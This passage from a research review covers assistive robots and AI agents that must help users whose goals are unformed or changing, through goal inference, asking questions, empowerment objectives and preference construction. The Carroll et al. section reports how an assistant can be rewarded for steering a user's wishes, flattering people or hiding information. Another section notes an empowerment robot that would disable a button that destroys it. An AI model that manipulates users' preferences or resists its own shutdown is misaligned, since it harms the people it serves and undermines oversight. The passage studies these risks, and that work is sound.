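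The questionnaires showed no significant difference between the two versions in workload or any other measure, and both scored below average on usability. Nobody built the radio alone or with a robot that kept an explicit estimate of the goal, so the study can't show whether the robot's help reduced workload or whether an explicit estimate would have helped more.

The goal never varied in the Radio task, where participants read a manual beforehand and practised building the same radio. In the other tasks, people could vary the blocks or the order of assembly, so the robot had to respond to their next step. But in every task, all participants knew what to build from the start, and none switched to building something else.

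### When the instruction changes or is missing

Other work from 2026 tested VLAs and similar policies with changed instructions. These tests should be easier than inferring a change of mind, because the user states the new goal. In *DeRail* (2026), a robot started one task and then received the instruction for another. The results below are for π0.5 on two sets of simulated tasks.

| Tasks and time of switch | Success after the switch | Success with correction |
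|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, step 10 | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| LIBERO, step 25 | 34.4% | 44.4% |
| CALVIN, steps 9–15 | 23.3% | 77.1% |
| CALVIN, steps 15–21 | 5.8% | 54.6% |
| CALVIN, steps 21–27 | 0.8% | 14.2% |

Later switches were harder for all five policies tested. In the demonstrations, a gripper close to a bowl almost always then grasps it, so the image can outweigh the new instruction.

The correction finds tasks whose recorded movements passed near the arm's current position. It asks the same policy what it would do under each of those instructions, then pushes the arm away from the answers:

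a = a_new + Σ (λ / d_j)(a_new − a_j)

Here a_new is the movement for the new instruction, a_j is the movement for a competing task j, and d_j is the arm's distance from that task's recorded movements. The sum runs over the competing tasks, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The method needs no retraining, but it needs a list of possible tasks with recordings of each. This is similar to the list of goals that these policies were meant to avoid needing. A simpler version uses only the old instruction and is less effective.

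A new instruction may be present in a policy's network without controlling the robot. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept a scene the same but asked for an object other than the one paired with that scene in training. Linear probes on the network's activations could accurately identify the requested object, but in simulation, four policies still went for the usual object in 86.5–98.3% of trials. On real robots, two of them completed the requested task in only 5.8% and 3.3% of trials. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Causeway*, found that a new instruction's effect on movement fell by a factor of 10 to 100 just before contact with an object, although the instruction still changed the network's representation of the text.

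These findings make the evidence from Overcooked harder to interpret. If a probe can recover a partner's speed or goal from a network, the network contains that information, but the policy may not use it. The Overcooked agent did assign jobs to suit its partners, which is better evidence that it used the information than the probe results alone.

These policies have even more trouble when the user says nothing. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six trained models an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen. All six started moving in every trial, and five completed some unrequested task in 30.5–94.0% of trials. Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of them. Their training examples always paired an instruction with movement, so they had never learned to wait for one. A robot with such a policy might well start cooking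 before the woman at the fridge had said anything.

Jang and colleagues conclude that a robot should explicitly represent what it is about to do and whether to start, but their results don't show that this is the only remedy. When they trained a model to hold still if it received no task, it stopped completing unrequested tasks, although its arm still drifted and it still acted on impossible requests.

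Several systems for unclear requests supplement the policy with a separate component or an extra input. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses a separate vision-language model to decide whether the robot should act, ask the user or request retraining. *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (2026) uses a separate reasoning stage to identify objects that might suit a remark such as "I'm thirsty". *Gaze2Act* (2026) adds the user's gaze as an input, partly because people may change their target while the robot is moving.

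### A planner that learns to ask

A policy can also learn to ask questions without keeping a separate estimate of what the user wants. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to prepare breakfast in a simulated home described in text. At each step, the model reads the request and everything that has happened so far, then outputs either a physical action or a question. BALI uses the entropy of its belief to decide when to ask, whereas this model asks when training has made a question the most likely next step.

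The ADAPT benchmark has eight tasks, such as making an omelette, and 16 simulated users with about 14 preferences each. A user might want non-dairy milk, or want the cereal poured before the milk. Another language model answers questions on the user's behalf, and short programs check which preferences the finished breakfast satisfied.

The training method, Reflection-DPO, uses a teacher that has the user's list of preferences and a student that doesn't. The student attempts a task, and at each step the teacher suggests an action. Suppose the teacher would add almonds to the cereal but the student wouldn't. The student then proposes a question that might have led it to the teacher's choice, such as whether the user wants toppings. The method measures how useful the question is by

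Δ = P(a_T | q, h) − P(a_T | h)

where a_T is the teacher's action, q is the question and h is the history. If the question makes the student sufficiently more likely to choose the almonds, it becomes the preferred response for that step. If not, the teacher's action can take its place, unless the student would have been very unlikely to choose it. Training then makes the preferred response more likely than the student's original one, using a standard method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which also keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

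Patel and colleagues trained the model with 12 users at a time and tested it with the other four. The table gives results for these unseen users.

| Version of the planner | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Untrained | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Untrained, writes out its reasoning | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Trained on the teacher's actions only | 16.5% | 0.9 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
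| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Teacher, given the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

Reflection-DPO did almost as well with unseen users as with those from training, for whom it satisfied 44.1% of preferences. It seems to have learned how to find out a user's preferences, rather than just learning those of the training users. The eight breakfast tasks were the same, though, so the test doesn't show that it would ask good questions about other tasks, such as tidying a shelf.

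The student trained only on the teacher's actions did worse than a model that was never allowed to ask questions. The teacher already has the answers and doesn't need to ask for them, so a student that copies it learns to act as if it had them too. The student chose its own actions during data collection, so it was trained on its own mistakes, but it also needed examples of how to get the missing information.

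Nine or ten questions about one breakfast would still annoy many people, and the training didn't penalise unnecessary ones. Some of the questions list options, such as sugar, milk or vanilla syrup for coffee, which could help an undecided person. But the simulated users had all their preferences from the start, and the request always named the meal. ADAPT therefore tests whether a robot can discover hidden preferences within a known task, not whether it can help a user who has no clear goal.

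### Finding out what went wrong

Without a separate estimate of the goal, a user can't check what the robot has inferred or correct it directly. If GOOD's list includes "almonds", someone could delete the word. With the VLA, the user can only change what she is doing and see whether the robot responds. She can at least tell the ADAPT planner "no almonds", and the sentence stays in its history, but nothing shows whether the planner will act on it.

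Failures of these policies are also harder to explain. In *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026) point out that an explicit belief lets investigators tell whether the robot misjudged the situation or made a poor decision. GOOD's list allows the same kind of check. With an explicit belief, engineers can also replace the belief estimator without retraining the policy, or restrict what the robot does when its uncertainty is high.

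However, a written list of goals may not explain the robot's actions either. Some VLAs write out their reasoning before they move, which looks like an explicit account of their aims. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves a robot's actions from reasoning that reflects how it chose them. They compared a driving model's responses to 200 test examples before and after further training. Its planned routes often improved even when its written reasoning stayed the same or got worse, which suggests that the reasoning did not determine the route.

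In *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), researchers corrupted a VLA's written reasoning before it acted. The robot's actions were sensitive to which objects the text mentioned, but not to the order of steps or to words about location. A list of goals might therefore affect which jar a robot fetches but not when it does so. *Do What You Say* (2025) addresses the mismatch between a robot's written plan and the outcome of its movements. Foutter and colleagues made reasoning more consistent with actions by rewarding consistency in training, but they note that consistent reasoning can still be a justification produced alongside the decision.

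This objection applies to GOOD, whose action model reads the conversation as well as the list. It applies much less to a robot that calculates its action from the list, as BALI does by adding up scores for each dish and preference. A designer can guarantee that the estimate matters by giving the policy no other information about the user. But the policy then can't make up for anything the estimate leaves out, such as a breakfast that isn't on the list.

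## Helping by keeping the user's options open

A robot can avoid the problem of a missing breakfast by making more outcomes possible for a person and letting her choose, without estimating her goal. If the woman stands at the fridge without a goal, such a robot might clear the counter and bring down a heavy pan that she can't reach. Researchers have built several assistants around this idea, using a measure called *empowerment*.

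### Measuring what a person can bring about

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 to measure how much an agent's actions can affect its surroundings. It is the maximum mutual information between a person's actions and the states that result:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

Here, s is the current state, A is the person's action or sequence of actions, S′ is the resulting state, and H is entropy, measured in bits. The mutual information is the amount by which knowing her action reduces uncertainty about the resulting state. The maximum is taken over every way she could choose among her actions, so the robot doesn't need to know which outcome she favours.

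Suppose the user can reach four distinct states of the kitchen, each by a different action. If she chose each action equally often, the uncertainty about the result would be log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and knowing her action would remove all of it. Her empowerment is therefore 2 bits. If the robot opens the pantry door and she can now reach eight states, her empowerment rises to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A second door into the same pantry would add nothing. Unreliable controls add less than reliable ones. If a coffee machine has two buttons and each makes the right drink 90% of the time and the other drink 10% of the time, the choice between them adds 0.53 bits instead of 1.

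This suits a user with an unformed goal because it depends on what she could make, which is definite even when she doesn't yet want anything in particular. The robot also can't become confident that she wants a breakfast she never intended. But a jar of honey at the back of the cupboard adds to her empowerment whether or not she knows it is there. A robot could therefore raise her empowerment without helping her think of anything to eat, whereas Kim and colleagues' experiment suggests that undecided people benefit from seeing concrete options.

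### Moving blocks and landing a spacecraft

Early tests compared empowerment with goal inference. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) simulated a person on a grid, trapped by blocks too heavy for her to move. A robot could move the blocks but couldn't see which square she wanted to reach. The table shows how often she reached it and how many steps she took on average when she did.

| Robot's method | Trapped in a corner | Trapped in the centre |
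|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, right goal among two candidates | 100%, 4.4 steps | 100%, 2.6 steps |
| Goal inference, right goal missing from the candidates | 92%, 4.5 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90%, 4.4 steps | 50%, 2.3 steps |
| Empowerment | 100%, 5.2 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |
| Robot knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.9 steps |

Goal inference worked best when the robot's list of possible goals was short and included the user's actual goal. When the list was long or left out her goal, the robot sometimes put a block on the square she wanted to reach. She then waited beside it, which gave the robot no further evidence about her goal, so neither made progress. The empowerment robot, which tried to keep her options open, always freed her but took a less direct approach.

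Du and colleagues then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site between two flags. A program acting as copilot could override the player's commands. Its reward was

R = R_original + c E_human

where R_original depended mainly on landing at the site, E_human stood for the player's empowerment, and c set how much empowerment counted. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so the researchers simulated ten random continuations from each state and measured how much the craft's final position varied.

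Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot, compared with 17% when its reward didn't include empowerment. The copilot had learned to slow and steady the craft. Players agreed more strongly that it made parts of the task easier (6.4 vs. 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They also reported more control, but that difference wasn't significant after correcting for the number of questions.

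The copilot couldn't see the landing site, but its training still rewarded reaching it. The study therefore shows that empowerment can improve an assistant trained on people's goals, but it doesn't show that empowerment can replace such training. When c, the weight on empowerment, was too high, the copilot kept the craft hovering instead of letting it land.

### Learning to estimate a person's influence

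Random sequences of actions are a poor guide to what a person can achieve in a complicated environment, because most of them lead nowhere useful. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis et al., 2024) instead measures *effective empowerment*, the influence a person's actions have on the future given how she actually behaves.

Their method trains a neural network to represent situations and future states as lists of numbers. The list φ takes account of the state s and the actions of both the robot and the human, φ′ leaves out the human's action, and ψ represents a future state g. Training makes φ and φ′ match the ψ of states that really followed. The robot's reward is then

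r = (φ(s, a_R, a_H) − φ′(s, a_R)) · ψ(g) ≈ log [P(g | s, a_R, a_H) / P(g | s, a_R)]

apart from a constant. Suppose the woman takes out the blender, and this raises the probability of a finished smoothie from 1/4 to 1. If a smoothie follows, the reward is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the robot were going to make a smoothie whatever she did, the ratio would be 1 and the reward 0. The robot therefore earns more when outcomes depend on her.

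On the grid with two blocks, this method eventually did about as well as AvE, though it learned more slowly. With five or more blocks, it did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tested the method in Overcooked, with a simulated partner trained to imitate people. The table shows average scores.

| Kitchen layout | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
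|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In Coordination Ring, the assistant learned to follow its partner's lead instead of finishing a nearly full pot of soup. It waited until the partner had put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to the same pot.

Reward inference did no better than random actions in two of the three kitchens, so the comparison with it is less informative than it looks. A better method of inferring goals might have outperformed the assistant. Myers and colleagues didn't test the assistant with real people, and the simulated partner's goal was always to make soup.

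### Code assistants that stop at a decision

More recently, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. Their method, Empower, trains an assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop when the programmer has a decision to make. It chooses the longest continuation whose probability stays high enough:

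i* = max { i : −log₂ P(next i tokens | text so far) < η }

Suppose the next four tokens (words or parts of words) in a program have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.40. The probability of the whole continuation is 0.95 for one token, 0.86 for two, 0.77 for three and 0.31 for four. With the threshold η set to 0.32, this probability has to stay above 0.80, so the assistant learns to suggest only the first two tokens.

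This saves the programmer from typing text that would have given her little influence over the result. A kitchen robot could similarly put out a bowl and spoon, which every breakfast needs, and then wait. It could do this whether the user had a goal the robot didn't know or hadn't formed one yet.

Ellis and colleagues trained the assistants without human feedback, on 4,138 programs written by a language model. In tests with a simulated programmer, an assistant based on Llama-3.1-8B helped solve more than twice the share of problems with Empower as with the best alternative.

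Eighteen people were then asked to work on a programming problem for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One was the trained model, and the other was the same model without the training, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 14 | 4 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 44 characters | 82 characters |
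| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

These averages imply that each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the untrained model. People therefore seem to have liked Empower because it interrupted them less with text they didn't want, not because it wrote more of the program. An assistant trained only to make fewer and shorter suggestions might have pleased them too, but the human study didn't include one. The participants also had a set problem with tests to pass, so their goal was clear.

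### Options that nobody wants

Empowerment counts every distinct state equally, including those nobody cares about. Judging the importance of text by how unpredictable it is has the same weakness, since a programmer's choice of variable name may be hard to guess and make no difference to what the program does.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an extreme example of this. A person has one of four goals and three steps in which to act. A robot can either let her reach any of the goals, or block them all and give her a board of seven switches that do nothing useful.

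With the board, she can flip one of seven switches or none at each of three steps, which gives 8³ = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits. With the goals available, she can reach one of four goals at one of the three steps, or none at all, which gives only 13 possibilities, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment would therefore give her the board.

Myers and colleagues prove that empowerment does help people get what they want under certain conditions:

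√E ≤ (β / e) J

Here E is effective empowerment, J is the person's average reward over all the goals she might have, e is about 2.72, and β measures how reliably she chooses actions that lead to higher reward. If β is 5, an empowerment of 0.25 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.27, and an empowerment of 1 guarantees at least 0.54 out of a maximum of 1.

The result depends on three main assumptions:

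- The person's possible rewards are spread uniformly over all states, so no state is more likely than another to be one she wants.
- She can eventually reach every state.
- The robot looks far enough into the future.

The switchboard violates the assumption of uniform rewards, since nobody wants any of its settings. Kitchens do too, because far more people want porridge in a bowl than on the floor. Myers and colleagues note that other reward distributions would require a correction favouring the states people are more likely to want. To make that correction, a robot would need to know something about people's goals after all.

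Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only a minimum for the average over all goals, so a robot could raise a person's empowerment and still make her particular goal harder to reach. The proof also requires her to have a definite reward function from the start. It therefore applies when the robot doesn't know her goal, but not when she hasn't formed one, which is the case empowerment seems best suited to.

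Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose measuring how well a person could attain many possible goals instead of how many states she could reach:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

C(s, g) is the probability that she would attain goal g if she tried, reduced if attaining it would take a long time. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, four breakfasts that she can certainly make are worth log₂ 4 = 2 bits, while eight that she has a 50% chance each of making are worth log₂ (8 × 0.25) = 1 bit. The useless switches are worth nothing, because they don't help her attain any of her possible goals.

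This measure also discourages a robot from offering too many choices. If a person sometimes picks the wrong item, and does so more often from a long menu, the best length is about

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, this comes to about six items. A robot that only maximised empowerment would offer as many items as possible.

Heitzig and Potham don't require the robot to guess which goal a person has, but somebody has to supply the possible goals and a model of how she would pursue each one. Their measure of what she can attain gives every goal on the list equal weight, so if the list includes every arrangement of the fridge magnets, the robot may give those arrangements priority over breakfast. They have analysed the approach only mathematically, and some of its consequences are worrying. For most settings, their robot would let the person pause it but would disable a button that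 would destroy it, since losing its help permanently would leave her able to attain less.

### Users who have made up their minds

Someone who has chosen a breakfast usually wants to eat it, not to keep the alternatives available. Pouring milk over the last of the cereal rules out several other breakfasts, but a robot shouldn't discourage it. In a more serious example from Myers and colleagues, a couple who have a child can take fewer kinds of holiday, so an assistant that maximised the couple's options might try to stop them from starting a family.

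Experiments confirm that keeping options open can be inefficient when the user has a definite goal. In the centre of Du and colleagues' grid, the person took almost twice as many steps with the empowerment robot as with one that inferred her goal from a short, correct list. Puig and colleagues also tried empowerment in place of their goal-inferring helper in simulated homes, but it saved the user little time. They concluded that effective help required inferring the goal during the task.

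Effective empowerment partly answers this objection, because it considers what a person does instead of everything she could do. If she keeps adding onions to one pot, the robot can help her influence what happens to that pot. Heitzig and Potham's robot would also eventually obey an irreversible command, because a goal she can never carry out adds nothing to her power. It would first ask her to confirm the command, in case she had made a mistake. In one example, where she gives the wrong command 10% of the time, it asks once.

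### Two people in one kitchen

Keeping one person's options open can close off someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this on small grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The researchers trained the assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer and pursue the user's goal. The table shows the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random.

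| What the assistant could do | Maximising empowerment | Inferring the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Sometimes the assistant blocked the bystander's way, and sometimes it left her trapped in a corner because freeing her wouldn't help the user. Goal inference did at least as much harm in every row, so the problem isn't unique to empowerment, though the difference was significant only for the assistants that could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated her movements as interference. The empowerment assistant already accounted for her movements when it estimated the user's empowerment.

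One remedy is to train the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this increased her empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals with the retrained assistant.

Heitzig and Potham instead give priority to whoever has least power:

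P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I_h)

Here I_h is each person's power in bits, and ξ controls how strongly the measure penalises inequality. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give a total of 1 bit, but 3 bits for one and 1 bit for the other give only 0.68 bits. If both start with 1 bit, no gain for one person can make up for the other losing her last bit. A robot with this objective would have a reason to keep a shared kitchen usable for both people, though the researchers haven't tested whether it would succeed.

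### When to start pursuing a goal

A robot could keep options open while a person is undecided and pursue her goal once she has one. The timing matters because late help saves little work, while Zhang and colleagues, who built MindZero, point out that committing early to a wrong goal can do harm. Du and colleagues noted that switching to empowerment would have helped the simulated person whose goal the robot had blocked, but they left a combined method to future work.

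Heitzig and Potham suggest a way to move gradually between the two. The robot would weight each possible goal by its current probability instead of counting all goals equally:

Σ p(g) C(s, g)^ζ

If every goal is equally likely, the robot keeps the user's options open as before. As one goal becomes more likely, the robot increasingly acts to achieve it.

Suppose the woman might want a smoothie, a parfait or oatmeal. If the robot clears the counter, she has a 0.8 chance of managing whichever she chooses. If it blends the fruit, she can certainly have a smoothie but has only a 0.5 chance of managing either alternative. With ζ = 2, clearing the counter scores 0.8² = 0.64. If the probability that she wants a smoothie is p, blending scores

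p + 0.5²(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.75p

Blending is therefore better only if p is above 0.52. If a different step made the smoothie just as certain but left the alternatives at 0.79, the robot should take it whenever p is above about 0.04. How confident the robot needs to be before it commits to an action depends on what that action rules out.

This combination is still only a proposal, but some existing assistants do part of what it describes. Puig and colleagues' helper stays idle until it is confident enough to act. The planner in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals it considers possible. If the quickest route to the most likely goal would make another likely goal unreachable, it can choose a different route. It can therefore keep some options open without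 measuring empowerment, but only for goals on its list.

A robot that uses probability to decide when to switch can also mistake browsing for a decision. In the breakfast example, the parfait's probability rose well above 0.52 while the woman was only browsing, even though "not decided yet" was on the list. A robot considering a step as hard to undo as blending the fruit would therefore have committed to the parfait too early. It might do better to wait for an action she would be unlikely to take while browsing, such as spooning the yoghurt into a glass.

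## Preferences that form during the task and robots that influence them

A robot can wait for a clear sign that the user has decided, but this works only if the robot doesn't cause the decision. If the woman at the fridge has no breakfast in mind, she may spoon yoghurt into a glass because the robot has just put both in front of her, and the robot would then have correctly predicted a preference it helped create.

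### Asking can create the answer

Psychologists have found that people often work out what they prefer only when they are asked or have to choose. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews the evidence, including an experiment that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino. They offered gamblers pairs of bets like this one, in which each chip was worth 25 cents.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
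|---|---|---|---|
| Likely win | 11/12, gains 12 chips | 1/12, loses 24 chips | +9 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12, gains 79 chips | 10/12, loses 5 chips | +9 chips |

When people had to choose between a likely win and a long shot, they took each about equally often. When they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the likely win. Slovic's explanation is that people focus mostly on the chances when choosing, but when setting a price they start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough. Neither answer is better evidence of what they really preferred.

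The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding with an experiment that addressed 13 possible objections, but the preference reversals persisted. A robot that asks the woman to choose between oatmeal and a parfait might therefore infer a different preference from one that asks her to rate each out of ten, even if both interpret her answers correctly.

The effect has limits. Reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like restaurant meals instead of money, and researchers eventually eliminated them in markets with repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic applies the idea mainly to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. Someone who has eaten oatmeal for years probably knows whether she likes it, but she may not yet have an opinion about a new recipe or how a robot should arrange her kitchen.

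Simon and colleagues (2008) note that people are often unsure what they prefer and change their preferences as they decide. An estimate of what a user wants could therefore be out of date before she has finished choosing, even if nothing in the kitchen has changed.

### Plans with gaps

A person without a definite goal may still have made some decisions. Ram and colleagues drew on Michael Bratman's idea that people commit to an end and fill in the plan as they go. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman argues that even before the plan is complete, the commitment raises questions about how to carry it out, rules out conflicting options, and normally stays in place unless there is a reason to reconsider.

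Suppose the woman intends to eat something healthy before she leaves at eight. At ten to eight, that intention rules out anything that takes half an hour to bake, but it doesn't settle whether she will have a smoothie or a parfait. A robot can rely on what she has settled, for example by leaving the oven off. But if it assigns probabilities to the smoothie and the parfait, it is forecasting which she will choose rather than discovering an intention she already has, and its own actions can change that forecast.

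### Whether stable values are enough

On an opposing view, people's particular choices follow from lasting values, which a robot could learn before any goal exists. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) summarises research suggesting that a person's broad ranking of values, such as achievement, security and caring for others, generally changes only over years. If the robot has learned that the woman cares about her health and hates being late, it might predict a smoothie before she has thought of one.

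It is hard to predict people's particular choices from their general values. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who had reported how much they valued seven qualities of chatbot answers and then rated 29,347 answers. Features the survey had not mentioned, such as length and formatting, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as measures of the seven qualities in the answers' text. People's stated values revealed little about which concrete features they rated highly.

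*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) reports a similar gap for an assistant that learned from many simulated users. The assistant could learn how preferences commonly vary, but not fully determine how a particular person wanted them applied. Real participants rejected reasonable suggestions that came too early or too late.

The two views are compatible if values rule out some options but leave several to choose from. If the woman cares about her health, she might rule out doughnuts and still have a dozen breakfasts to consider. A robot that knows her values can avoid suggesting doughnuts, but her choice among the dozen has to depend on something else, which could be whatever the robot happens to do next.

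### A user whose wishes the robot can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a mathematical model of this problem. As in an assistance game, θ determines how the person values each action and its result. But θ can now change at every step, according to

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the situation becomes s′ and her wishes become θ′, given the current situation s, her current wishes θ and the assistant's action a. Both outcomes can depend on a, so the assistant can change what she wants as well as what is on the counter. Carroll and colleagues let θ include anything that affects her judgment, such as beliefs and moods.

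Suppose the woman wants a smoothie, and the robot is clumsy with the blender but makes excellent oatmeal. In the first step, it can either wash the fruit or praise the oatmeal, and the praise would make her want oatmeal instead. In the second step, it makes one of the two breakfasts. The table shows how she would score each action, depending on what she wants when she judges it.

| Robot's action | If she wants a smoothie | If she wants oatmeal |
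|---|---|---|
| Step 1: wash the fruit | 2 | 0 |
| Step 1: praise the oatmeal | −1 | 3 |
| Step 2: make a smoothie | 4 | 1 |
| Step 2: make oatmeal | 1 | 10 |

One natural objective is to add up her satisfaction at each moment, judged by what she wants then. Under this objective, washing the fruit and making a smoothie scores 2 + 4 = 6. Praising the oatmeal annoys her slightly at first, but once she wants oatmeal the robot can satisfy her completely, for a total of −1 + 10 = 9. The robot therefore does best by steering her towards the wish that is easier for it to satisfy, even though it is rewarded only for her satisfaction.

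Steering can take longer to become worthwhile. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Leaving him alone gives a reward of 10 per step. Showing him conspiracy theories gives a reward of -100 at first, then 100 per step once he believes them. After two steps this totals 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone, but after three it totals 100, compared with 30. For a simple class of cases in which the change is permanent, they prove that steering becomes optimal if the system plans far enough ahead and the person's average reward would be higher afterwards.

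Someone who starts without a preference is probably even easier to steer. If the woman didn't mind what she ate, the praise for oatmeal wouldn't annoy her, and the −1 in the table might be 0.

The argument that the robot did nothing wrong because the woman ends up happier depends on comparing her scores from before and after she changed her mind. If a 10 she gives once she wants oatmeal were worth only 5 on her earlier scale, steering would total 4 and the robot should make the smoothie. Carroll and colleagues point out that philosophers disagree about whether such comparisons make sense, and that current methods of learning rewards may not be accurate enough to support them.

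### Whose wishes should count

A designer could instead have the robot judge everything by what the user wanted at the start. Praising and making the oatmeal would then score −1 + 1 = 0, so the robot would make the smoothie without trying to change her preference. But suppose the robot washes the fruit, and she then decides on her own that she wants oatmeal because the morning is cold. The smoothie is still worth 4 and the oatmeal 1 by her original preferences, so the robot makes the smoothie, even though she now values it at 1 and the oatmeal at 10.

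A robot with this objective may also push her wishes away from where they started, or try to stop them from changing, which Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. An assistant that served his original ambition would keep encouraging him long after he had become miserable.

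The model requires a score for every action, so if she has no preference at the start, the closest it can come to representing her unformed goal is to score all the breakfasts equally. Those scores give the robot no reason to make the parfait rather than the oatmeal, even after she has settled on the parfait.

Judging every step by her final wishes accounts for her changing her mind, but it rewards steering even more. Once she wants oatmeal, she also approves of the earlier praise, so steering scores 3 + 10 = 13, while helping with the smoothie still scores 6. Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard chatbot training on human ratings resembles this objective. People judge an answer after reading it, so training can reward a model for flattering them or hiding information.

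They also describe how a robot might behave in the cooking game Overcooked if players came to enjoy whichever job they did. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who enjoys only serving gets one bonus point per soup, while one who enjoys only adding onions gets three. If a player started out enjoying serving, a robot that maximised her satisfaction at each moment could block the plates until she took up adding onions. A robot that served her original preference could block the onions in case she came to like adding them. Both robots would get in her way in order to maximise a version of what she wants.

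Carroll and colleagues examine five other objectives.

| What the assistant aims for | Attraction | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Her satisfaction at the next step only | It has no reason to invest in changing her | Influence that pleases her at once still pays, as with clickbait |
| The wishes she would have developed without it | She can change her mind naturally | It can't help her improve on that, and may still influence her |
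| Her current wishes, as long as it doesn't alter how they develop | It rules out influence | It may be able to do very little |
| One set of wishes that the designer considers right | The standard is clear | Somebody has to choose the set, and serving it can still change her |
| Only behaviour that every version of her would accept over doing nothing | No version of her is worse off | Doing nothing may be the only such behaviour |

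They conclude that all eight objectives either risk causing unwanted influence or are too cautious to be useful in many settings. Banning influence outright would rule out a good teacher or therapist. Another of their examples uses the same numbers as Bob's, but in this one the assistant nudges a tired woman to exercise, and she is glad once she feels energetic. Many people would accept the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories, so the numbers alone can't determine which influence is acceptable.

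The analysis assumes that the designer knows every preference the person could have and how each action would change it. A real robot would know far less. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people usually manage to help one another acceptably without having solved the problem.

### A robot arm and three bins of sweets

Experiments offer some evidence that a robot's help can affect a person's decision. In *Examining the Effects of Anticipatory Robot Assistance on Human Decision Making* (Newman, Biswas and colleagues, 2020), people chose between three bins of unfamiliar sweets, and a robot arm handed them their choice. Participants could keep the sweets, so they had a reason to choose what they liked, but they had no assigned goal and had to form a preference during the trial. This makes the study unusually relevant to users who start without a clear goal.

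The researchers tracked where participants looked, using a discreet sensor beside the bins, and treated the bin that drew most of their recent attention as the likely choice. They didn't ask participants what they wanted beforehand because asking might have influenced their preferences. After five seconds, the robot moved towards the bin the person seemed to like most, moved towards the one they seemed to like least, or stayed still, with 33 participants in each group. The participant then pressed a button to choose.

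Among participants who saw the robot move to their predicted favourite bin, 42% chose that bin, compared with 33% of those whose robot stayed still. The groups were small, so this is a difference of about three people, and it wasn't significant. Moving towards the predicted least favourite bin had no significant effect either.

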